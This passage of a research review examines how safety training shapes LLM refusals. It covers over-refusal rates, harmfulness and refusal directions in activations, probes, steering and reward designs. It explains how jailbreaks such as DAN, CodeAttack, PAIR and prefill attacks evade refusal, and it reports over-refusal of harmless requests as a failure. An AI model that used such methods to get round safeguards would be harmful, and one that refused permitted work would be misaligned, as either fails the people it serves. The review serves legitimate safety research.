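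Reflection reports that refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% during reinforcement learning and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. During distillation, refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%. These are relative changes, not percentage points. Pivots count as refusals, but an answer to a harmful request counts as a failure even if it withholds the dangerous details. The "harmless" requests include sensitive ones that may call for a cautious answer.

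Reflection gives absolute rates only for the released model, so the first two rows of the table are calculated backwards from those rates. The calculation assumes that each change is relative to the previous stage and that all the figures come from the same evaluation.

| Stage | Harmful refused or pivoted | Harmless answered | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training (estimate) | 86% | 83% | 2.0 | −0.1 |
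| After reinforcement learning (estimate) | 93% | 74% | 2.1 | −0.4 |
| Released model | 88.9% | 81.5% | 2.1 | −0.2 |

On these estimates, reinforcement learning hardly improved Beam's ability to tell the requests apart. It mainly made the model more willing to refuse, and distillation reversed more than half of that shift. In Lee and colleagues' runs, Qwen's criterion also shifted toward refusal under the probability reward.

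The mix of prompts may explain much of the shift. Reflection used five harmful tasks for every harmless one. A model that maximises its pass rate on this mix should refuse whenever a request is more likely to be harmful than harmless, which includes requests that look mostly innocent because harmful tasks are so common. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, the same policy would refuse any request with a probability of harm above one in six. In the standard signal detection model, the best criterion for Reflection's mix is ln(1/5)/d′, or about −0.8 for a d′ of 2.1, and Beam moved part of the way there. The calculation is rough because Reflection also removed tasks that the model already handled reliably, and safety tasks made up only 5% of the whole training mix.

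In an early version of the safety model, increasing the size from 100 to 501 billion parameters with the same data and recipe reduced over-refusal by 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%. Because over-refusal fell so much more than the pass rate, the larger model was probably better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This also fits the view that safety training elicits knowledge a model already has, since the larger model presumably knew more about harm before that training began.

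### Caution or keyword matching

A model may refuse harmless requests out of caution even if it can distinguish them from harmful ones. If its developer considers a missed harm nine times as bad as a false refusal, the best policy is to refuse whenever the model's estimated probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Such a model would refuse many requests that were probably harmless, as the developer wanted. Alarming words are also evidence of harm, because they are more common in harmful requests. A high rate of false refusals therefore doesn't prove that a model is just matching keywords.

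Beam's behaviour looks fairly consistent with a threshold of this kind. It failed to comply with 12% of clearly harmless requests and 29% of sensitive but permissible ones. It refused or pivoted on 83% of harmful requests with ambiguous intent and 95% of clearly harmful ones. Jordan provides some evidence about commercial models by rewriting 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions, as requests for explanations of the same topic. The models no longer refused 263 of them. A model that reacted only to topic words should have kept refusing many.

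Other results are harder to explain by caution alone. In *RefusalBench*, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of benign biology prompts but only 51.9% of borderline ones, whereas a model applying a single risk threshold should refuse more of the borderline prompts. However, the reversal came from four areas of biology that involve design, so GPT-5.5 may have judged the risk differently from the people who sorted the prompts. The synonym experiments give more direct evidence. When Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita replaced the most alarming word in harmful requests, refusals fell by 1 to 10 points, even among edits that both judges considered equivalent. A model that responded only to harm should have refused these requests as often as before, because they were still harmful.

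To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary harm and wording independently, as in the earlier comparison of three refusal policies. Human raters would estimate the probability of harm for each prompt, and the researchers would fit

log-odds of refusal = a + b × (rated harm) + g × (alarming wording)

They would repeat the test with instructions that made the model more or less cautious. If false refusals came only from caution, the instructions would change a but leave g near zero. Keyword matching would give a positive g at every level of caution. The clearest case of keyword matching would be a model that refused to explain how to kill a Python process but helped someone trick a grandmother into signing away her house, because no threshold on the probability of harm could produce both responses.

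The raters would have to see the exact wording, since a word can change how likely a request is to be harmful. Running the test before and after training with a binary safety reward would show what the model had learned from the reward. If b rose, the model had learned to respond more to harm. If only a rose, it had become more cautious, and if g rose, it had become more sensitive to words.

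## Is harm represented apart from refusal inside the model?

Refusal rates can show that a model responds to harm, but not whether it represents harm separately from refusal. If the two are separate, a model could represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, and training could change one without the other. Researchers look for representations of both in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token.

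### Extracting a direction and steering along it

In Llama-3.1-8B, each of these lists has 4,096 numbers, so an activation is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. To find a direction for harm in that space, researchers usually run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. They average the activations for each set at a chosen layer and token, then subtract:

v = (mean for harmful prompts − mean for harmless prompts) / length of the difference

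The division gives v a length of 1, so for a new prompt with activation h, the dot product h · v measures how far h lies along v. This makes v a simple probe.

Researchers can also use v to change the model's behaviour, which they call steering. They either add a multiple of v to the activation, giving h + αv, or remove the activation's component along v, giving h − (h · v)v. For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 5), the reading h · v is 7. Adding 2v moves h to (6.2, 6.6) and raises the reading to 9. Removing the component along v leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is zero.

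Steering is stronger evidence than reading, because if a change along v alters what the model writes, later layers must depend on that part of the activation. However, *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering with a direction that separates two classes very well can produce the opposite of the intended behaviour.

The refusal direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They extracted candidate directions from different layers and tokens, and scored each on how well removing it suppressed refusals, how well adding it induced them, and how little it disturbed the model otherwise. In five of six Qwen and Yi models, the best candidate came from the last token of the prompt. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.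 Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 100%.

The direction strongly influences refusal, but this does not show what it represents. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so the two averages differ in both harm and refusal. Describing refusal with a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 refusal directions and found that they produced different styles of refusal, such as citing the model's inability to act.

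### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt

Software for chat models adds formatting tokens after the user's message to mark where it ends. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when these tokens were missing, much as Liu and colleagues later found for a GRPO-trained Qwen3-4B. This suggested that refusal forms at the formatting tokens, after the model has processed the request. Zhao and Huang's team therefore compared the activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt. Both activations can contain information from the user's entire message.

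To separate harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues studied harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the activations for these exceptions with two averages, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. At the end of the request, both kinds of exception were closer to the average for requests that were equally harmful or harmless. At the end of the prompt, which includes formatting tokens after the request, the activations instead grouped by whether the model would refuse. The researchers also checked the other formatting tokens and the tokens just before them. Both kinds of exception grouped by harm in every model only at the last token of the request.

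The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the result at the end of the prompt. The activation there might still represent harm but represent it incorrectly for these requests, and that might be why the model refuses or complies. To test this, they extracted a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. The two were nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 would mean identical directions. But adding either one to a harmless request made the models refuse, so refusals alone could not distinguish them.

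Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not, so recognising harm now required an affirmative answer. They illustrate the results with two requests.

| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Harmfulness direction added | Certainly |
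| Make a cake | Refusal direction added | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Harmfulness direction reversed | No |
| Make a bomb | Refusal direction added | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes a model decline an ordinary request but answer "Certainly" to the question about harm. This is persuasive evidence that the direction changes how the model assesses the request, because a push towards either refusing or agreeing words could not produce both effects.

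The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret because it produced "No" for both the cake and the bomb. In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues suggested that this direction may simply elicit words that express refusal. If so, the "No" for the cake does not show that the model still judged the request harmless, since steering would have produced "No" anyway. Researchers could test this by using neutral answers such as "A" and "B" and swapping their meanings in half of the trials.

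With some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, the refusal signal fell but the activations at the end of the request still indicated harm. The harmfulness direction also varied more between kinds of risk than the refusal direction did. A model may therefore have several representations of harm that feed a common refusal mechanism.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests and found that the harmfulness signal stayed largely the same. This makes it more likely that Saha and colleagues' models also kept a representation of harm when they lost their safety behaviour.

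The researchers also built a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to the average for harmful requests or for harmless ones. Its accuracy was similar to that of Llama Guard 3 8B, and sometimes better. It detected 75% of the harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 through persuasion, while Llama Guard 3 detected 17.8%. A detector that flagged every request would score 100% on this test, because all the requests were harmful. But Latent Guard also did particularly well on harmless requests that the models had refused, which such a detector would get wrong.

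### Where the directions diverge, and what happens when training couples them

The harm and refusal directions are more separate in some layers than in others. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted both from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The directions were most alike around layer 12 and moved apart in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. At layer 27 they were nearly perpendicular.

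Chua and colleagues then measured three kinds of successful jailbreak at layer 27. DAN prompts, which ask the model to play an unrestricted character, activated the harmfulness direction but not the refusal direction. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, activated neither. PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites the request, activated the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction. The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which the refusal direction alone determines whether a model refuses, because the models complied even though it was active.

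They also averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the response. Once a model was answering a DAN or PAIR prompt, its activations resembled those during other harmful responses, regardless of how it had represented the prompt. The activations therefore contained information that could be used to stop a harmful answer after it had begun, but the model did not use it. One would expect this in a model with shallow alignment.

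HARC is also a training method, which aims to make the two directions active together. For a harmful prompt, it minimises

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the end of the request, p_ref is the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the end of the prompt, and m is a target value. The loss is zero once both similarities reach m. For a harmless prompt the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both to zero or below. Similar terms apply to the response. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's. The harm labels are still binary, but they are used to train the activations as well as the words of the response.

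The table compares HARC with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. The second column averages the success rates of four jailbreak methods. The d′ values are rough calculations from the other two columns, with every failed attack counted as a refusal.

| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded | Safe XSTest prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 43.0% | 10.9% | 1.4 |
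| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.7% | 23.9% | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 63.2% | 9.1% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 25.7% | 33.9% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 3.1 |

Supervised training mostly made the models more likely to refuse. With HARC, they resisted more attacks and refused fewer harmless prompts, while their average scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Part of the reduction in false refusals may come from a term in HARC, absent from the supervised version, that keeps answers to harmless prompts close to the original answers. Even so, the same labels had a very different effect when training used them to shape the internal representations directly.

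HARC helped least against CodeAttack, whose success rate on Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. These prompts hardly activated either direction, so the loss had little activation to act on. Chua and colleagues conclude that their method strengthens a model's existing recognition but does not create it, which fits the elicitation view and shows its limit. The coupling is also fragile, since fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples broke it.

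### What a probe may be reading

All of these directions come from comparing two sets of prompts, and harmful and harmless sets tend to differ in more than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined how much this matters by training probes on last-layer activations at the last token, each with one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. Naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, were usually more than 95% accurate on the same task.

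The probes did far worse on unfamiliar datasets. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B that scored 99.5% on familiar data detected 29.0% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. Some other probes detected almost none.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. A probe trained on AdvBench classified only 20.6% of these harmless prompts correctly and flagged the rest as malicious. Its accuracy rose to 96.0% when the researchers reworded the same prompts to change their structure, so it had been relying mainly on how the instructions were phrased. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which shows that alarming words misled them too.

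These experiments show what the probes learned, which may differ from what the model represents. If every harmful training prompt has a format that the harmless ones lack, a probe can use either harm or format and score equally well. A high score on such data, or a sharp drop on new data, is then only weak evidence about whether the model represents harm.

Maruyama and Pace's exploratory study, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, shows that a high score for separating harmful from harmless prompts can be weak evidence that a model represents harm. They followed harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints (saved versions) of the open model OLMo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. They measured each direction's AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. The AUC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the model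 could not have learned anything about harm. The two sets of prompts used different words, which was enough to separate them even in an almost random network.

On test prompts rewritten with different vocabulary, the early AUC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. It then rose unevenly during pretraining and was high by the end. On prompts from Wang and colleagues with matched structure, the model with random weights was near chance and later checkpoints did better. The model therefore develops something during training that distinguishes harmful prompts, but an ordinary test hides this because its scores are high from the start.

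### Whether better probes transfer

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested a possible way to make probes more reliable. Before reading the activations, they added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it. They repeatedly trained a probe on 12 of 13 benchmarks and tested it on the remaining one. They work at Zenity, a security company that could use such probes to monitor deployed systems.

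Telling the model to label the message malicious or benign raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, whose AUC was already near the maximum. Telling it to read the message carefully made little difference. But asking for the label "A" or "B", without saying what either meant, worked about as well as naming the real classes, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. The improvement therefore seems to come from asking for any classification, so David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

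Their results are more encouraging than those of Wang and colleagues. On HarmBench, a benchmark it was not trained on, the probe for Llama had an AUC of 0.81 without the added instruction and 0.91 with it. Training on many datasets probably helped, because the probe could not then identify every malicious prompt by a single format. The measures also differ. AUC depends only on how prompts are ranked, while Wang and colleagues used a fixed cut-off, which can fail on new data even if the ranking holds. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) also reports a detector built on internal activations that outperforms open guard models and generalises better to unseen benchmarks. However, a detector can transfer well between datasets by combining many surface cues, so these results do not establish whether it detects harm itself.

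Several controls can narrow the possibilities:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Test on datasets that the probe did not train on | The probe learned one dataset's habits |
| Harmless prompts with the structure of harmful ones | It reads instruction format |
| Harmless prompts with alarming words | It reads trigger words |
| The same test on word counts and on an untrained network | The prompts are separable without any understanding |
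| Requests for which harm and refusal disagree | It reads the coming refusal |

### Whether steering escapes the objection

Steering answers part of the objection. Adding the harmfulness direction to a request about a cake led the model to answer that the request could cause harm. This should not have happened if the direction captured only an irrelevant pattern in the dataset. Later layers evidently use the direction when the model assesses harm.

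This doesn't show that harm activates the direction. The direction could instead represent alarming vocabulary that the model relies on to judge harm, and adding it to the cake request would still change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Only carefully matched prompts can test what activates the direction, because steering tests only its effect on the rest of the model.

The harmless requests that models refused partly provide such a test. Models often refuse these because they resemble harmful ones, but the activations at the end of the request were closer to the average for harmless requests. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita tested a direction on XSTest's prompts, which are more closely matched in wording. But they identified that direction by how words pushed the model towards refusal, so their result does not show that harm and refusal are represented separately.

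Steering can also damage a model, and a changed answer may then mean very little. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem steered a Llama model that they had fine-tuned for safety. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 35.5% to 16.5%, and to zero when they doubled the steering strength. The same kind of steering did little damage to their Gemma models. A useful control is to check that adding a random direction of the same length does not have the same effect.

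### What safety training changes

Even strong evidence that a model represents harm would not show that a reward taught it to. The model could have acquired the representation during pretraining, and safety training might then have connected it to refusal or left it unused. Zhao et al. and Chua et al. extracted their directions from chat models that had already undergone safety training, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities. That requires measuring the same model before and after safety training.

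Du and colleagues compared base models with their supervised and fully trained versions. Training hardly changed the direction that separates true statements from false ones, and the base model's truth direction worked about as well for steering as the trained model's own. Training changed the refusal direction a great deal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the model's own refusal direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%. Removing the direction from a supervised version lowered them to 36%, and removing the base model's direction lowered them only to 95%. Training therefore rebuilds much of the refusal mechanism while leaving at least one other kind of judgement intact. Du and colleagues did not measure a separate harmfulness direction, so it remains uncertain whether training preserves the representation of harm, as it does for truth, or changes it substantially, as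 it does for refusal.

Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness across training. Directions found well into pretraining also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the finished chat model, and directions from the finished model worked on checkpoints going back to roughly the same point. This suggests that the model had a usable representation of harm long before safety training. The largest later change in the directions came with supervised fine-tuning, after which they stayed much the same through DPO and in the final model.

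They also steered the finished model with directions from each stage of training. Directions from late pretraining had modest effects on refusal, while directions from after safety training had much larger effects. Safety training may have strengthened the link between harm and refusal, or the later directions may simply have suited the finished model's activations better. The tests also used prompts from ordinary harmful and harmless datasets, which have the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues identified.

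Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the training method matters by training three base models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about safety, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The table gives the share of StrongREJECT prompts that drew harmful responses, then the share of safe XSTest prompts the models refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
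|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Each training method produced a different refusal direction, and all of them differed from the base model's. Plain supervised training and ORPO gave fairly similar directions, while training with reasoning gave a more distinct one in all three models. In Llama and Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts grew gradually across the layers after training with reasoning, but peaked in the middle layers after the other two methods.

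The researchers also traced which parts of each model caused refusals by copying activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts. The parts that mattered varied with both the training method and the model. Some rankings of the parts by importance were unstable. For the supervised and ORPO versions of Gemma, rankings from resampled data had correlations of only 0.45 and 0.39. The comparison between methods is also imperfectly controlled, because ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other methods used 20,000.

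If the training method changes how a model computes refusal, results from supervised or preference-trained models may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues excluded methods that train a model on responses it generates during training, including GRPO with a binary safety reward, because these would have made the comparison harder to control. Like Du and colleagues, they measured one direction between harmful and harmless prompts, without separating harm from refusal.

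*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) follows OLMo 3 7B through the reinforcement learning stage as well. It found that fully safety-trained models gave far fewer harmful responses even after the researchers disabled refusal and supplied the start of a harmful answer. Safety training therefore changed more than the tendency to refuse. But this result concerns a model's capacity to write harmful text, which could decline without any change in how well the model recognises a harmful request.

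None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a binary safety reward on the representation of harm. Researchers could test this by extracting both directions before and after training a model with GRPO and such a reward, using prompts matched for wording and format. If the reward taught the model about harm, harmful and harmless requests should become easier to separate at the end of the request, especially for kinds of harm that the original model confused with harmless requests. If the reward only taught the model to use what it already knew about harm, the separation should stay about the same, but steering along the harmfulness direction should affect refusals more. If the reward taught only a habit of refusing, the refusal direction should change while the harmfulness direction and its influence on refusal stay the same.

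## Do graded, reasoned or competing rewards teach better discrimination?

If a reward is too coarse to teach a model to recognise harm, a more informative one should do better. Developers have tried graded safety scores, a second score for helpfulness, written reasoning, and separate rewards for different parts of a response. They usually change several of these at once, and often the training prompts too, so it is usually hard to tell which change helped. An improvement may also come only from a change in how readily the model refuses.

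### Building a reward from true/false statements

An early attempt came from OpenAI. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a written safety policy into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is

R = R_help + w₁φ₁ + … + w_Nφ_N

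R_help comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the φ values are mostly the estimated probabilities, and the w values are weights. The researchers fitted the weights so that an ideal refusal of a harmful request would score at least 1 point higher than a preachy one, and a preachy one at least 1 point higher than forbidden content. If R_help is 2 for a harmful answer and 0.5 for an ideal refusal, the statements must add at least 2.5 points more to the refusal than to the harmful answer.

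They compared this reward with one learned from human safety ratings. The table gives their automated results for the largest models, with d′ and the criterion calculated from the two rates. The table counts every safe response as a refusal, which is only roughly true.

| Reward | Safe responses | Harmless prompts answered | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 87.0% | 97.8% | 3.1 | 0.4 |
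| With human safety ratings | 99.0% | 84.4% | 3.4 | −0.7 |
| With true/false statements | 94.0% | 95.0% | 3.2 | 0.0 |

Mu and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in one F1 score, which favours balance. The model trained with the statements scored 94.4, against 91.1 for the other model. Measured by d′, the two models separated the two kinds of prompt about equally well, but the one trained with the statements had a better-placed threshold. Using the statements also took far less human labour, since the researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand.

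The human ratings ran from 1 to 7, so the comparison did not test a fine reward against a coarse one. Varying the size of the model that judged the statements was more informative. Larger judges labelled the statements more accurately (94% for the largest, 44% for the smallest). These more accurate labels taught better discrimination, since the models trained with them refused fewer harmless prompts at about the same level of safety.

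### Paying for help within safety limits

OpenAI later changed what it asked of the response. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each response for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1, and multiply them:

r = h × s

A response that seriously violates the safety policy gets a safety score (s) of 0, and one with a minor violation gets an intermediate score. A response can earn a high helpfulness score (h) by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. The table uses invented scores to illustrate this for a question with both legitimate and dangerous uses.

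| Response | s | h | h × s | Binary safety reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Partial answer without dangerous detail | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Fuller answer with a minor violation | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Full harmful answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The binary reward gives the first three responses the same score, while the product scores the partial answer highest. This difference comes mostly from the helpfulness score. If s could only be 0 or 1, those three would keep the same order, and only the minor violation would lose its reward. Grading safety also has a drawback here, because the fuller answer would beat the partial one whenever its s exceeded 0.78.

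The researchers tested the method in a controlled comparison of two models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. One learned to comply or refuse. The other learned from examples to choose between a direct answer, a limited safe answer and a refusal with alternatives, and was then trained on the product reward. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the second model was safer on dual-use prompts, where intent is unclear, and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. On a 1-to-4 scale, its safe responses were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts and more than one point more helpful on malicious ones.

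That last gain may not show better discrimination. The scale gives 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for safety education and 3 for useful alternatives, so a model could gain a point or two by learning a longer refusal template. The dual-use result is harder to explain that way because the model became safer without becoming less helpful on benign prompts.

The remaining failures were also milder. Among unsafe responses, the share with moderate or high potential for harm fell for all three kinds of intent. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained one, and gave the worst rating to a third fewer of the new model's responses. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for illicit help, though Yuan and colleagues think the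 extra failures were of low severity. A graded safety score could produce this pattern, since it penalises small violations less than large ones.

OpenAI's released models show larger differences than the controlled pair. GPT-5 Thinking, trained with safe-completions, was 9 percentage points safer than the refusal-trained o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. But the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. In the controlled pair, safety on the biological prompts was the same and only helpfulness rose, by about half a point.

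This training also changes what the model has to discriminate. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a firework composition from a distance, but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. A model trained on the product reward has to judge what its answer would enable, and d′ for refusals does not measure that judgement.

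*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that fits this aim better. It has 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. Each response gets a helpfulness score from 0 to 1, or zero if it is unsafe. GPT-5.4 had the highest average of 20 models, but it scored only 0.56. It could recognise a risk and still fail to act on it. After giving an unsafe answer to a dual-use prompt, it could often identify, when shown the prompt again, that the answer should have been limited or refused.

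The test also suggests that high-level answers may not be a safe middle course. Across models, the judge rated 58% of high-level answers to dual-use prompts unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task. These figures depend heavily on the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose harm ratings on dual-use prompts differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale.

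### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

The method in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, called TARS, gives each kind of prompt its own reward. For a harmful prompt, a moderation classifier scores the answer for several kinds of harm. If m is the highest of these scores, the reward is

r_s = 1 if m < 0.1, and 1 − m otherwise

For a harmless prompt, the reward is r_n = σ(g), where g is a general reward model's score for the answer and σ maps that score to a value between 0 and 1. A helpful answer with a g of 2 earns 0.88, and a refusal with a g of −2 earns 0.12. Either reward becomes zero if the model does not write its reasoning in the required format.

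On harmful prompts, this reward is hardly more informative than a binary safety reward, because a bare refusal and a helpful safe answer both earn 1. Any improvement in discrimination must therefore come from the harmless prompts, the reasoning or both.

The researchers briefly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on about 3,600 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, then ran GRPO on 2,000 prompts, varying the harmful share from 10% to 90%. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary requests, and half were requests from OR-Bench that sound harmful. For each model, they measured resistance to four kinds of attack on HarmBench requests and the share of safe XSTest prompts it answered. Raising the harmful share made the models safer but also made them refuse more, so each training method produced a curve of trade-offs between safety and answering safe prompts. Moving along a curve is like changing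 the criterion, whereas a method with a better curve is better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

TARS had the best curve. Reinforcement learning with the same rewards and prompts but no written reasoning did worse, and this comparison isolates the contribution of reasoning fairly well. Reinforcement learning without reasoning still did better than supervised training with reasoning, so reasoning alone does not explain TARS's result.

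Other ablations changed the prompts and rewards:

- With only harmful prompts and the safety reward, the reward soon levelled off, responses became much shorter and the model refused harmless requests too.
- When the general reward model scored the harmful prompts instead, the results lay close to the curve for mixed prompts and split rewards. The split mainly gave a wider range of compromises.
- Adding the harmless prompts that sound harmful reduced refusals without reducing safety.

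The second result suggests that some reward for helpfulness is essential, but that the choice of prompts it applies to matters less. The third is consistent with the evidence on refusal triggers, where a few well-chosen harmless prompts also helped more than a large general set.

The researchers also looked for a change in the model's representations by projecting its last-layer activations into two dimensions. They found that TARS left the widest gap between attack prompts and safe XSTest prompts. The attack prompts came from GCG, which searches for token strings that make a model comply. These strings look nothing like ordinary questions, so the gap could reflect the prompts' format as easily as their harmfulness.

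### Rewarding harmful thoughts and safe answers

Written reasoning can improve discrimination only if it affects the decision. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that reasoning in existing models is often a "rubber stamp" for a response the model was going to give anyway. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters and scored the reasoning and the answer separately for harm. The reasoning was usually safe, but when it was harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

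This shows that reasoning and answers agree, but they would also agree if the reasoning determined the answer. The prompts were all plainly harmful, so a model had little reason to consider a harmless reading. Ma and colleagues provide better evidence for the rubber-stamp view. They found that their model's safety depended much less on its written assessment than on its decision line.

Kim and Kumar's remedy is to reward a model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. On a harmful prompt, with reasoning z and answer y, the two rewards are

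r_h(z) = min(M(z), 0.3) and r_s(y) = 1 − M(y)

where M is the highest harm score from a moderation classifier. On a harmless prompt, the whole response receives a helpfulness reward that also penalises refusals. The training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

They first added r_h and r_s and applied the total to every token. Answers soon became safe, and from then on differences in reward came mostly from the reasoning. The reasoning grew increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. They then skipped responses whose answers were already fully safe. In the remaining responses, harmful reasoning usually appeared alongside harmful answers, so training made the reasoning safer, which was the opposite of what they wanted.

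The final method, SEAR, applies r_h only to reasoning tokens and r_s only to answer tokens. Three invented responses illustrate the difference.

| Response | r_h | r_s | Advantage from the total | Reasoning advantage | Answer advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reasoning, safe answer | 0.3 | 1.0 | +1.11 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| Safe reasoning, safe answer | 0 | 1.0 | +0.20 | −1.41 | +0.71 |
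| Harmful reasoning, harmful answer | 0.3 | 0.2 | −1.31 | +0.71 | −1.41 |

When GRPO uses the total reward, it penalises the third response's reasoning for the harmful answer that followed. With separate rewards, it penalises only the answer, so the model can learn to recover from harmful reasoning. SEAR also skips responses whose answer advantage is zero, which prevents the reasoning reward from dominating training once all the answers are safe.

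Kim and Kumar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each reward, using the same data and starting model, and averaged the weights of four runs per method. They scored each method by the quadratic mean of its resistance to two kinds of attack and the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts it answered. The model trained only on answer safety and helpfulness scored 0.892. Adding the reasoning reward to the total raised the score to 0.910, and SEAR, which applies that reward to the right tokens, scored 0.930, so the reasoning reward and its placement contributed about equally.

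The quadratic mean is a lenient summary, since a model that refused everything would score 0.71. If each model's two rates were equal, the increase from 0.892 to 0.930 would mean d′ rose from about 2.5 to 3.0, but unequal rates could give a different result.

SEAR also did best on a version of the prefill test in which another model supplied several sentences of harmful reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, its answers averaged 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the model without the reasoning reward and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B. Training gave it practice at recovering, but its advantage over the version with the added total (0.894) was small. The reasoning can also contain harmful instructions, so developers would have to keep it from users.

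### What finer grades do by themselves

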